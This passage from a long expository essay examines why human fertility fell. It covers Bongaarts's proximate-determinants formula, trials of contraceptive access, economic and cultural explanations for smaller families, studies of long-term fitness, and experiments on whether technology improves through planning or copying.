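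- $C_c$ is for contraception. It is 1 if nobody uses any, and 0 if every fertile woman uses a perfect method.
- $C_a$ is for abortion. It compares actual births with the births there would be without abortions. One abortion prevents less than one birth on average, since the woman can conceive again sooner than if she had carried the pregnancy to term.
- $C_i$ is for infertility after birth, which lasts longer if the mother breastfeeds or the couple abstains.

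*Proximate Determinants* (2017), a set of course notes on the formula, derives $C_i$ from the time between births. Without breastfeeding, a woman is infertile for about 1.5 months after a birth. She then takes 7.5 months to conceive, loses two months on average to miscarriages and is pregnant for nine, which makes 20 months between births. If infertility lasts $i$ months instead of 1.5, the interval is $18.5 + i$ months. $C_i$ is the first interval divided by the second, or $20/(18.5 + i)$.

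The contraception factor is $C_c = 1 - 1.08ue$, where $u$ is the proportion of married women who use contraception and $e$ is its average effectiveness. The 1.08 is there because infertile women have less reason to use contraception, so users are more fertile than average. If 65% of women use methods that are 95% effective,

$$C_c = 1 - 1.08 \times 0.65 \times 0.95 \approx 0.333$$

Suppose also that TF is 15.3, $C_m$ is 0.65, $C_a$ is 0.95 and $C_i$ is 0.85, which corresponds to about five months of infertility after each birth. Then

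$$\text{TFR} = 15.3 \times 0.65 \times 0.333 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 2.7$$

If nobody used contraception and the other factors stayed the same, women would average 8.0 births. In practice the other factors would probably change too, because more women would seek abortions.

In this example, contraception removes 5.3 births if applied last, but 10.2 if applied first, to the full 15.3. Dividing divergence between planning and surroundings raised the same problem of order. *Proximate Determinants* gets around it here by using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Contraception then accounts for 63% of the reduction from 15.3 to 2.7, partnership for 25%, infertility after birth for 9% and abortion for 3%. The order no longer matters, but only because the formula assumes that each factor removes the same proportion of births regardless of the others.

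These shares don't measure how much people planned. A woman who breastfeeds has fewer births even if she doesn't know about the connection, and a man may marry late because he is waiting for a job. In Niger in 2012, where women had an average of 7.6 births, infertility after birth lowered fertility by 41% and contraception by only 6%. In Colombia in 2010, where the average was 2.1 births, the figures were 28% and 60%. Low fertility like Colombia's depends much more on people trying to avoid births.

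The figures for Niger and Colombia come from Bongaarts's 2015 revision of the formula, which corrects six faults. For example, the original formula counted the protection twice when a woman took the pill while breastfeeding, and it ignored sex outside marriage and other unions. In 36 countries where women averaged 4.46 births, the original overestimated the average by 1.19 births and the revision by 0.04. Bongaarts took the maximum from the same 36 countries, so this comparison doesn't show how well the formula would predict births elsewhere. Estimates for single countries are still often wrong by half a birth or more.

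In the revision, contraception also has a smaller effect, removing 27% of births in the average country instead of 37%, so the worked example may exaggerate its effect. The constant is uncertain too. The course notes give it as 1.18, which would lower the result from 2.7 births to 2.2. In *The Proximate Determinants of Fertility*, Ortega and Sánchez Páez (2020) make the more basic criticism that the formula imputes each factor's contribution from overall indicators, such as the proportion of women using contraception, instead of estimating it from the data.

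### Small families before modern methods

French couples began to limit their families in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most of Europe and long before cheap rubber condoms. They used withdrawal and abstinence, and historians think withdrawal accounted for most of the reduction in births. In 1778, Jean-Baptiste Moheau, who wrote about the French population, complained that even villagers had learned to cheat nature. Parish registers don't record contraception, but they show that wives were having their last child at younger ages, as one would expect if couples stopped once they had enough children.

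Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, also uses European history to argue that low fertility doesn't require modern contraceptives. Around 1800, European countries had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, while the poorest countries in 1990, excluding China and India, had 38. But Pritchett notes that Europeans also married late, which can lower the birth rate even if married couples don't limit births. France had 32.9 births per 1,000, more than Sweden (28.7) or Norway (27.2), although Scandinavian couples had hardly begun to limit their families. The age at which French wives stopped having children is therefore better evidence for withdrawal.

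The formula gives a rough estimate of how much withdrawal can lower fertility. The course notes assume an effectiveness of 0.70 for every method less reliable than the pill, including withdrawal. If 65% of the women in the worked example used such methods, the whole group would average 4.1 births, about half the 8.0 expected without contraception but well above the 2.7 expected with better methods.

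### Whether supply or desire matters more

If couples can halve their fertility without any equipment, how many children people want may matter more than better contraceptives. Pritchett argues that better contraceptives matter very little. He compared surveys from several dozen developing countries and found that desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility between countries. On average, women had about one more child in countries where they wanted one more.

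A mother of six may say she wanted six only because she doesn't want to call any of her children unwanted. Mothers can say they want no more children without calling any they have unwanted, so Pritchett also used the proportion of women with two, four or six children who said this. The result barely changed. He also points out that contraceptives cost very little compared with raising a child, so their price should seldom determine whether a couple has another one.

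Bongaarts (2021), in *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility*, replies that comparing countries at one point in time gives a misleading picture of change over time. Women who want eight children need nearly all their fertile years to have them, which leaves little time for an unwanted birth, while women who want four have many fertile years left over. Unwanted births therefore tend to rise as desired family size starts to fall, then decline as more couples use contraception well. A straight line drawn through countries at different stages can hide both the rise and the decline.

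Bongaarts compared repeat surveys from 54 countries, taken on average in 1996 and 2014. Total fertility fell by 0.84 births per woman, and a drop in unwanted births accounted for 40% of that decline. The proportion was only 14% in sub-Saharan Africa but 65% in the other regions. Earlier estimates that he cites range from 26%, in *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, to 47%. In Pritchett's repeat surveys from 17 countries, however, desired fertility fell by 1.32 births and actual fertility by only 1.08, which suggests that the decline did not come from fewer unwanted births. Bongaarts's newer data cover more countries and a longer period, so they deserve more weight.

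Bongaarts also credits the strongest family planning programs in Africa with lowering fertility by about 1.5 births per woman, partly by reducing the number of children women wanted. This is harder to establish. He compared changes within countries and accounted for women's schooling, but a government that builds a good program may also be changing many other things, so experiments are more useful here.

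### What happened when people got better access

The best-known experiments took place in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. In 1975, a project delivered free pills and condoms to people's homes. Pritchett reports that in its second year, fertility was 1.8% higher in villages with deliveries than in those without. In 1977, a much more intensive program began, in which a local woman visited each married, fertile woman every two weeks to discuss her needs and offer several methods, including injections. By 1980, total fertility was 5.1 children per woman in the program villages and 6.7 in the comparison villages.

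Pritchett accepts that this program worked, but he thinks it proves little about the effect of ordinary contraceptive supply. He calls the contraception it provided "cheaper than free" because the visits spared women the trip to a clinic and helped them cope with side effects and disapproving relatives. For each woman of childbearing age, the core services cost about 5% of the country's income per person, which he considered too expensive to repeat nationally.

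The lifetime effect was smaller than the early gap of 1.6 births. Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021), in *Thirty-five years later*, followed 1,820 women until 2012 and found that those from the program villages had 0.50 to 0.67 fewer births, depending on when the women were born. Much of the extra contraception had gone to women who wanted to delay their next child. Delaying births lowers the birth rate for a few years but may not change how many children a woman eventually has. The comparison villages also got similar services by 1989.

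Half a birth per woman is still a real effect. In *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, Joshi and Schultz (2013) estimated that fertility declined by about 17% in the program villages and found that the decline persisted until at least 1996. The program's effect on fitness is less clear. It also provided health care for mothers and children, and fewer children died, so the gap in surviving children was probably smaller than the gap in births.

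Free contraception alone had no effect on birth rates in a randomized trial among 14,545 households in Burkina Faso, even among women who had said they couldn't afford contraception (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024, *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*). Women at half of 100 health centers received vouchers covering the full cost of contraception for three years, and women at the other half got a 10% discount. About 92% of participants wanted more children, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, and many wanted six.

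A radio campaign in the same country did lower births, by 10%. *The Media or the Message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) reports on a trial in which eight of 16 local stations broadcast messages about family planning for two and a half years. The campaign changed women's beliefs about contraception but not how many children they wanted, and women who already used contraception began to use it more consistently. Perhaps these women already had a plan but were carrying it out badly. Both trials were too short to show whether women will have fewer children over their lifetimes.

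American couples already wanted fairly small families when the pill came on the market around 1960. The economist Martha Bailey compared states where old anti-obscenity laws banned the sale of contraceptives with states that had no such ban. After the pill arrived, birth rates among married women fell faster where selling it was legal. This suggests that a better method can help people already trying to avoid births a good deal.

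But even in the United States, contraception had most of its effect before most women had the pill. According to *Proximate Determinants*, contraception was already reducing births by 69% in 1965, and by 78% in 1973. That increase was enough to account for about three quarters of the fall in total fertility from 2.72 to 1.67, measured on a logarithmic scale. During those years, couples switched to sterilization and other methods as well as to the pill.

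Pritchett seems right that cheap contraceptives do little where women want six children, but he probably underestimates the effect of better methods and better information on women who want two or three. Desired family size fell for other reasons, such as schooling and lower child mortality. In Matlab and in the states Bailey studied, contraception mostly helped people act on wishes they already had.

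### How much planning each method takes

Birth control methods differ in how often a couple has to act. For each method, the table lists this frequency, the effectiveness assumed in the course notes, and the births per woman in the worked example if all users relied on it.

| Method | What the couple has to do | Assumed effectiveness | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Stop at the right moment every time | 0.70 | 4.1 |
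| Condom | Have one ready and use it every time | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Pill | Take it every day and renew the prescription | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Injection | Return every few months | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Implant or coil | Have it fitted once, then replaced after some years | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Sterilization | Have one operation | 1.00 | 2.4 |

The effectiveness figures are inputs to a formula, used in the notes for lack of better data, but measured failure rates show a similar pattern. By standard American estimates, about 20% of women who rely on withdrawal become pregnant within a year, compared with 13% for condoms, 7% for the pill and 0.1% for the implant. If couples used each method perfectly, the rates would be about 4% for withdrawal, 2% for condoms, 0.3% for the pill and still 0.1% for the implant. The gap between typical and perfect use, which is almost zero for the implant, shows how much a method depends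 on what people do after choosing it.

However, people can use birth control often without planning often, since taking a daily pill can be a habit. Withdrawal can become a habit too, but the difficulty is mainly self-control, because a man has to act against lust when it is strongest. A couple can therefore plan well and still have an unplanned child.

A widely used estimate is that about 121 million pregnancies a year worldwide were unintended from 2015 to 2019, nearly half of all pregnancies, and that about six in ten of these ended in abortion. "Unintended" includes pregnancies that came too early and those the woman never wanted. In the latest surveys that Bongaarts used, about a sixth of births were unwanted. Abortion lets a woman decide after conception, so she can avoid a birth even if nobody planned ahead.

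### When doing nothing means having no child

Suppose a couple can't agree on whether to have a third child and put off the question for three years. Assume that 85% of couples who use no contraception conceive within a year, and that all yearly rates stay the same. Without contraception, the couple will almost certainly conceive before they decide. The chance is about 49% with withdrawal and 0.3% with an implant. The couple's wishes and the amount of thought they give the matter are the same in each case, so only the contraception changes how likely their indecision is to lead to a child.

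This may matter because of how human drives evolved. Robert Wright, quoted in a 2010 Econlib post by Bryan Caplan, says that selection made people love sex, and then love the children who arrived nine months later, rather than giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children. Those two drives were enough as long as sex led to births by default. A woman with an implant can enjoy sex for years without a child arriving for her to love. To have a child, she has to want one beforehand and go to a clinic to have the implant removed.

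Caplan doubts that the wish for children is so weak. He notes that most women, and even most men, admit to some "baby fever," and he cites God's promise to Abraham of descendants as numerous as the stars. But a wish can be common and still too weak to overcome years of postponement. A commenter on the post asked why so many people use contraception whenever they can get it if they crave large families.

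Nearly all of the fall in births from contraception depends on someone having understood that sex leads to children, but much less of it depends on thinking ahead repeatedly. With an implant or sterilization, one decision covers years or a lifetime. Couples who relied on withdrawal had to keep up the effort for decades. In the worked example, withdrawal would still prevent about three quarters as many births as modern contraception if as many couples used it, though fewer probably would because it takes more effort.

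Even the decision to start birth control may involve little planning about children. A teenager may start the pill because of acne, or because her friends take it and her doctor suggests it. She might stay on it until she is thirty without considering how many children she wants. No survey shows how many women this describes, but they remain childless during those years by default and would have to plan to have a baby.

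## Why people came to want fewer children

Most couples who limit their families have some number of children in mind, and that number has fallen considerably in nearly every country. Contraception helps couples keep to the number they want but doesn't explain why they want fewer children than couples once did.

The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that births within marriage fall permanently only if couples meet three conditions. They must think of the number of children as something they can choose, see an advantage in having fewer, and have a method that works. French villagers met the third condition using only withdrawal.

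The condition about choice most clearly involves planning. When asked in surveys how many children they want, some women in high-fertility countries say it is up to God. A woman who thinks this way isn't comparing a family of three with a family of seven. Seeing an advantage in a small family may take less thought, because people can come to feel that it is better without working out why.

### How far births have fallen

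In the demographic transition, deaths usually fall first and births follow some decades later. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, distinguishes two stages. In the first, which ran from the late nineteenth century to about 1970 in most of Europe, the number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three. In the second, women began having their first child at around 30 instead of by 25, and fertility often fell below two. Outside Europe and its former settler colonies, fertility fell later but faster. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates marked reductions in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East to the twenty years after 1965.

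Women worldwide had almost five children each in 1950, according to *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the current figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacing the parents takes slightly more than two births per woman, because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world probably fell below that level in 2026. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

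Of the 20 largest economies, only Saudi Arabia is still above 2.1 births per woman, at 2.27, according to estimates for 2026 reproduced in *Startling Math of TFR* (MUFG, 2026). India is at 1.93, and South Korea is the lowest at 0.76. Official figures for 2025 put Germany at 1.32 (Simsek, 2026, *Fewer babies born in Germany in nearly 30 years, report shows*) and Japan at 1.14, after its tenth yearly fall in a row (Xinhua, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*).

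These total fertility rates drop when women delay births, even if the women end up with as many children. Pew Research Center's *Is U.S. fertility at an all-time low?* (2026) compares the American rate with the number of children that women in their early forties have had. In 1976 the rate was 1.74, but women of that age had 3.09 children on average, most of them born during the baby boom. In 2024 the rate was 1.60 and women of that age had 1.92 children, though we can't infer from this how many children women who are now 25 will have.

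### Number of children and spending on each

The economist Gary Becker treated parents as choosing both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. In a simple version of his model, a couple with income $y$ has $n$ children, spends $q$ on each and spends $c$ on everything else:

$$y = c + nq$$

Another child costs $q$, the amount a couple spends on each child, so children are more expensive for couples who spend more on each one. Spending an extra 1,000 dollars on every child costs 6,000 dollars in a family of six children and 2,000 in a family of two, so good schooling is cheaper for couples with few children. If schooling starts to lead to better jobs, parents spend more on each child, which makes another child more expensive. They then have fewer children, which makes schooling cheaper and leads them to spend even more on each child. A modest increase in the value of schooling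 could therefore cause a large fall in births. Becker also counted the mother's time as a cost, so a child costs more when women can earn more.

Children used to offset part of the cost of raising them by working. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes how they lose that role as economies modernize, while the skills they need take longer to teach.

Some evidence suggests that children benefited when their parents had fewer of them. In rural Aragón in Spain, short parents were especially likely to stop having children early, and couples who limited births had taller children, according to *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) traced 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden,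 between 1915 and 1929. People from families of one or two children got better school marks than people from families of seven or more, by a third of a standard deviation after adjusting for the family's social position and other differences at birth. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off.

However, parents who choose small families may differ from other parents in ways that researchers can't adjust for. Economists have tried to get around this by studying twin births, which give some couples one more child than they planned. In Norwegian records, Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes found that family size made hardly any difference to children's schooling once they accounted for birth order. Parents may still limit births because they believe another child would hold back the others, even if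 the true effect is small.

The parents in Becker's model calculate, but it is hard to tell how much real parents do. A couple who say they can't afford a third child have compared consequences, at least roughly. Their wish for their children to do well is a drive that is much older than schools. Their idea of what a child needs, such as a separate bedroom or a place at university, probably comes from the families around them.

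Kaplan and colleagues also explain why extra income doesn't automatically lead to more children. Among foragers, nearly all wealth was food, and better-fed women became fertile again sooner after a birth. The body therefore adjusted the number of births to the resources available. Money in a bank account doesn't affect ovulation, so a rich couple has more children only if they decide to or don't prevent them. Foraging takes years to learn, and Kaplan and colleagues argue that this left people ready to invest in their children's skills whenever skills bring in more resources. In a modern economy, that can mean twenty years of education.

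### When fewer children die

Parents who want two grown children need more births if many children die. If 60% survive, a couple needs six births to have a 96% chance that at least two grow up, and on average 3.6 will. The extra survivors are a side effect of having more children in case several die. If 98% survive, two births give the same 96% chance, and on average 1.96 children will grow up. Births fall by two thirds and surviving children by almost half, although the couple still wants two grown children.

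Couples who think like this are calculating, but lower mortality can also reduce births without any calculation. When a baby dies, breastfeeding stops and the mother can conceive again sooner, so when more babies survive, the gaps between births get longer. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues describe a similar effect in all animals that care for their young, since the death of one offspring frees time and energy for another.

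The decline in child deaths matches the timing of the decline in births only loosely. In England, births within marriage began to fall in the 1870s, but infant deaths stayed high until about 1900, although deaths among slightly older children had fallen earlier. Parents may take a generation to notice that children have become safer, and until then go on having families as large as the ones they grew up in. Falling child deaths can't explain much of the drop in births since 1970 in rich countries, where nearly all children were already surviving.

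### Competing for status

Parents may also invest in their children and themselves to keep up with other people. Kaplan and Lancaster connect modern low fertility to labor markets where people compete on skill. On this view, people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children. Today almost everyone in a rich country can afford to raise several children, so further striving doesn't lead to more descendants, and it uses time and money that could have gone to another child.

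The competition has no obvious end. A tutor may help one family's child get into a better university, but if every family pays for one, no child moves ahead and every child costs more to raise. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models in which such arms races push fertility down, especially when people mainly compete with others of their own class. Colleran also points out that most people can become parents but only one person can become chief executive of a company, so those who want the top job may have to give up more for it.

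Concern for status is a drive, and people learn from others which jobs and schools carry prestige. Planning lets them pursue status over decades. A law student who puts off children until she becomes a partner is comparing futures in some detail, though she may not consider how many descendants she would have in each. Someone who wanted status just as much but couldn't look ahead would show off more and study less, and might well have children earlier.

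### Copying smaller families

Coale led the Princeton European Fertility Project, which collected figures on births and marriages for several hundred provinces from the nineteenth century onward. Births began to fall in rich and poor provinces, in towns and in the countryside, often within the same few decades. If costs alone determined family size, one would expect the decline to begin only when each economy reached a certain stage. Neighboring provinces with the same language or religion tended to start together. In Belgium, births fell earlier on the French-speaking side of the language border than on the Dutch-speaking side, even between places with similar economies.

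This suggests that the idea of limiting births spread through conversation. However, a single province can contain both lawyers who limit their families and farmers who don't. Economists who later studied smaller districts found that wages and women's work had larger effects than the project had found. People who share a language may also share schools and employers, and Colleran warns that researchers can often read differences between groups as either cultural or economic.

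Better evidence comes from Brazil, where Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the television network Rede Globo, whose evening soap operas reached different areas in different years. Most of the leading female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the others had one. After the signal reached an area, a woman's yearly chance of giving birth fell by about 5%, and by more among poorer women. Births had not started falling before the signal arrived. Parents who could watch the soaps were also more likely to name their babies after the characters, which makes it more likely that the stories affected births, and not just having a television.

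Some viewers may have wanted to be like the characters. Others may have realized for the first time that a woman could stop at one child, and then thought about whether to do so themselves. The second group would have been planning, with television supplying Coale's first condition. The study can't distinguish imitation from planning.

A preference for small families can spread by copying, even though people who hold it have fewer children to pass it on to. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 couples in a village want small families and have 1.5 children each, while 90 couples have three each. If all the children adopted their parents' preference, only 15 of the 285, or 5%, would want small families. But if a tenth of the children from large families pick up the preference for small ones from a teacher, the number rises to 42, or 15%. Colleran describes a model by Kendal and colleagues in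 which such a preference spreads despite strong natural selection against it, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too much to the old custom.

In a related model, parents pass on a liking for education, and teachers then pass on a liking for small families. A third explanation is that relatives may encourage births slightly more than friends do. People who move to a city for work talk to fewer relatives, so they may hear less encouragement to have children.

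Most of these models assume that high-status people already have few children, so they can't explain why those people began to limit births. Studies of who talks to whom have also given mixed results on whether contraception spreads through social networks. Even when one person is clearly copying another, it can be unclear whether they are copying family size. A young man who imitates a successful engineer may copy her small family because he thinks it helped her, or he may copy only her long hours and have just one child as a result.

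### Waiting too long

Fertility can also fall below two children per woman when everyone still wants two. Suppose one woman in five doesn't find a suitable partner in time and has no children, and all the others have two. The average is 1.6, although nobody planned to have fewer than two. In the past, unplanned third and fourth children would have made up some of the shortfall. Kaplan and colleagues point out that effective birth control prevents these extra births but doesn't help people who started too late.

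They attribute the delay to longer education and more careful choice of partners, since divorce is common and both parents now contribute skills that take years to acquire. They expected more educated people to fall short of their desired family size most often. American survey data gave them a good deal of support, but they say their analyses are not definitive, partly because they did some of them before forming the hypotheses.

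Childlessness isn't new. The people in the Uppsala study had 1.7 children on average, but those who became parents had 2.3, so about a quarter had none, including some who died young.

NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) describes a woman in Vermont who had her first child at 37 and lost her job four months later. The cost of raising a child convinced her that one was enough, though she thinks she might have had more in another era. Her decision to stop was the kind of calculation Becker described, but she made it when she may have had few fertile years left.

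People who delay having children are often planning a career or looking for someone to love, and they may marry when their friends do. They may never have compared family sizes. If they end up childless against their wishes, their planning contributed only by taking up their fertile years.

### Whether small families pay off in later generations

Couples who have few children and provide well for them might still leave more descendants than other couples after several generations, which would make a small family a good long-term strategy. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of this idea were theoretical and didn't look at what people did.

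Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed data on fertility in modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude had fewer children, except among those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining thought this pattern was the central problem for sociobiological theory, which assumed that individuals use favorable conditions to spread their genes. But counting children can't rule out the possibility that having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. In the Uppsala data, however, people from better-off families had slightly more children. This was especially true of men, because many men from poorer families remained childless.

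In the early 1990s, Kaplan, Lancaster and others interviewed about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, partly to find out whether men with moderately small families had the most grandchildren. They found instead that men with more children had more grandchildren, even though children from smaller families got more education and earned more. Kaplan and Lancaster describe the sample as representative, while Goodman and colleagues call it opportunistic. The study did not look at generations after the grandchildren.

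The Swedish study went further. Goodman and colleagues followed all the registered descendants of the Uppsala group until 2009, by which time some had great-great-grandchildren. They estimated each person's long-term fitness as

$$F = \sum_d r_d\, v_d$$

where $r_d$ is the person's relatedness to descendant $d$, and $v_d$ is the number of further children that descendant could expect, given their age, sex and existing children. For example, a woman whose two children are past childbearing, and whose four grandchildren can each expect 1.5 children, scores $4 \times 0.25 \times 1.5 = 1.5$.

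Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children (correlation 0.84), among people from richer and poorer families alike, and did not level off even for the largest families. If limiting family size had increased fitness, estimated fitness would have peaked at an intermediate number of children. Descendants of small families did better at school and earned more, in some respects down to the great-grandchildren of the original parents, but they didn't leave more descendants.

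Couples who had many children may have been healthier than others, so the line may exaggerate what one more child would have added for a given couple. The study also covers only people born in one part of a country with a generous welfare state, where having many siblings may harm children's prospects less. Bolund (2017) discusses the study alongside others with conflicting results.

Some studies do find that people with more siblings have fewer children themselves. In Iceland, each additional sibling lowered the number of children a person had by 0.07, according to *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*. This effect is far too small for parents to get the most grandchildren by having only two children. Suppose an only child goes on to have two children, and each sibling lowers this by 0.07. Parents of two then get $2 \times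 1.93 \approx 3.9$ grandchildren, while parents of eight get $8 \times 1.51 \approx 12.1$. If the effect stayed the same for every additional sibling, parents would get the most grandchildren by having about 15 children.

An extra child probably added less to parents' fitness when people were poor. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. They found that extra births brought diminishing returns in fitness for landless families but not for families that owned land. This suggests that if couples maximized fitness, a couple with a modern income would have more children than a landless Finnish couple did.

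Colleran's review found no evidence that low-fertility families convert their advantages into more descendants. Modelers have also found it very hard to create conditions in which families that have a few children late outlast those that have many early. Having fewer children could still lead to more descendants if only the rich survive some future disaster, but that possibility doesn't explain why people limit births now.

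### Whether planning caused the transition

The fall from five or six children to two is a divergence from genetic fitness that depends mostly on planning. Lust and affection for babies don't make a couple stop after the second child, so someone has to consider having a third and prefer not to. Gaps between births also lengthened without planning after infant mortality fell, but this effect is too small to explain the size of modern families.

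Couples planned smaller families because they wanted their children to get good jobs, or wanted money and respect for themselves. Hardly anyone was trying to have fewer descendants for its own sake.

Planning was also probably more important at the start than it is now. The first couples in a village to limit their families had to go against what everyone around them did, and many must have thought about it. Their grandchildren could have two children because two was normal. If people today lost the ability to compare consequences but kept their habits and went on copying their friends, births might rise slowly, at least where women have contraceptive implants. The fall from about two children to 1.5 or fewer is harder to attribute. Some of it comes from couples who decide one is enough, and some from people who wanted two and waited too long.

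## Planning and copying in the history of technology

A woman who wants two children can stop at two by taking a contraceptive pill that she could not have invented herself. Her divergence from genetic fitness therefore depends partly on other people's work. Some of those people planned, but useful inventions can also come from luck, or from many people copying each other and keeping what works. Researchers disagree about how much of human technology came from each.

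### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* that humans live by outthinking other species. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defenses such as speed, armor or poison. A predator usually needs many generations to evolve a way around these defenses, but a human can invent a trap within one lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, faster than the prey can evolve a response.

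Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters filled a burrow with smoke, blocked the other exits and dug where they heard movement. After they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, one man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow, and the others dug where they heard the knot. They found the armadillo at once. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest.

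Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people probably plan better than chimpanzees but deny that this explains human success. They cite Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became trapped in Arctic ice off King William Island in 1846. Inuit had lived there for centuries, and the name of the main harbor, which means "lots of fat", suggests that food was plentiful. The sailors had about two years to work out how to live there, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island and survived, having learned from the Inuit how to hunt seals and make skin clothing. However, Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, and some may have had lead poisoning, so local knowledge might not have saved them all.

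The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and had good reason to want them, but nobody managed to make them again for about forty years. Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862, and the population grew.

Copying doesn't automatically improve anything. In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, people who copy to avoid the effort of learning become more common until many of them are copying outdated behavior. The population then does no better than if nobody copied. Copying helps if people make small improvements to what they copy or choose successful people to copy. A man whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, taper and the way its sinew is plaited. He gets a better bow even if only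 the plaiting matters and he doesn't know that.

Some practices might get worse if people thought about them more. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped the steps that don't affect the taste could therefore slowly poison her family.

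The same willingness to copy without understanding can spread harmful practices. Boyd and colleagues suggest that imitating prestigious people may explain why some people risk their lives on icy mountains or live in celibate seclusion. So copying can lower fitness directly, and it can also help build the technology that people later use to avoid having children.

### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a device can improve without its makers coming to understand it. In their experiment, published in 2019, students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements. Moving the weights toward the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, but moving the top and right weights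 outward gives it a better start, so the best arrangement is a compromise between the two.

Each student had five tries and earned more for faster wheels. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. After building, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster.

In 14 chains of five students, the average speed on the last try rose from 124 meters an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. Test scores barely changed, from 4.6 out of ten for the first student to 4.5 for the fifth. Guessing would give 3.3.

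In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next student, but this didn't noticeably speed up the improvement. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both effects. Students who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better and the other worse, probably because they tried fewer of the wheels that would have revealed the other effect. Other kinds of advice may be less restrictive. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) reports that people who inherited a rule of thumb explored more than people who inherited a finished solution, and that both groups outperformed the person they had learned from.

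The main criticism concerns the test of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a Lyon team that repeated the experiment, points out that students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often would have lost about a third of the points as a result. The Lyon team removed that answer, wrote longer tests and found that understanding improved along with speed.

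*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. Test scores rose slightly but had no relation to wheel speed. The theories people wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practiced building them.

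In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply to an earlier paper by two of the Lyon researchers. They say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role, only that technology can improve without a matching improvement in understanding. The later experiments make the flat test scores from Lille less convincing, but they don't show that better understanding produced the faster wheels. People may instead have learned how the wheel works by using the good arrangements they inherited.

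None of the three experiments measured planning directly. A student who moves the top weight outward because she imagines it pulling the wheel around is predicting a consequence, even if she understands only part of the physics. The students in Lille favored arrangements that would give the wheel a good start, so they weren't choosing at random. Planning can therefore contribute to each small change even when nobody understands the whole device.

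Evidence from outside the laboratory also points to partial understanding. A study of bow makers among Tanzania's Hadza foragers, discussed in *Cultural evolution* (2021), suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Using a tool may still take a good deal of foresight. The Past's *Technological evolution* quotes Högberg as saying that bows and arrow poison require "planning, patience and an understanding of cause and effect". That seems right about a hunter who has to follow a poisoned animal until it dies, but it doesn't show that the first person to poison an arrow had worked out what would happen.

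How much people need to understand may depend on how fast their surroundings change. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) found that groups more often passed on procedures when conditions were stable, and information about goals and causes when conditions varied.

### Folk methods of birth control

Withdrawal is simple enough that couples in many places probably thought of it independently. Anyone who knows that semen causes pregnancy can work it out, and others can learn it from friends without much thought. The method changed little over the centuries because there is hardly anything to improve.

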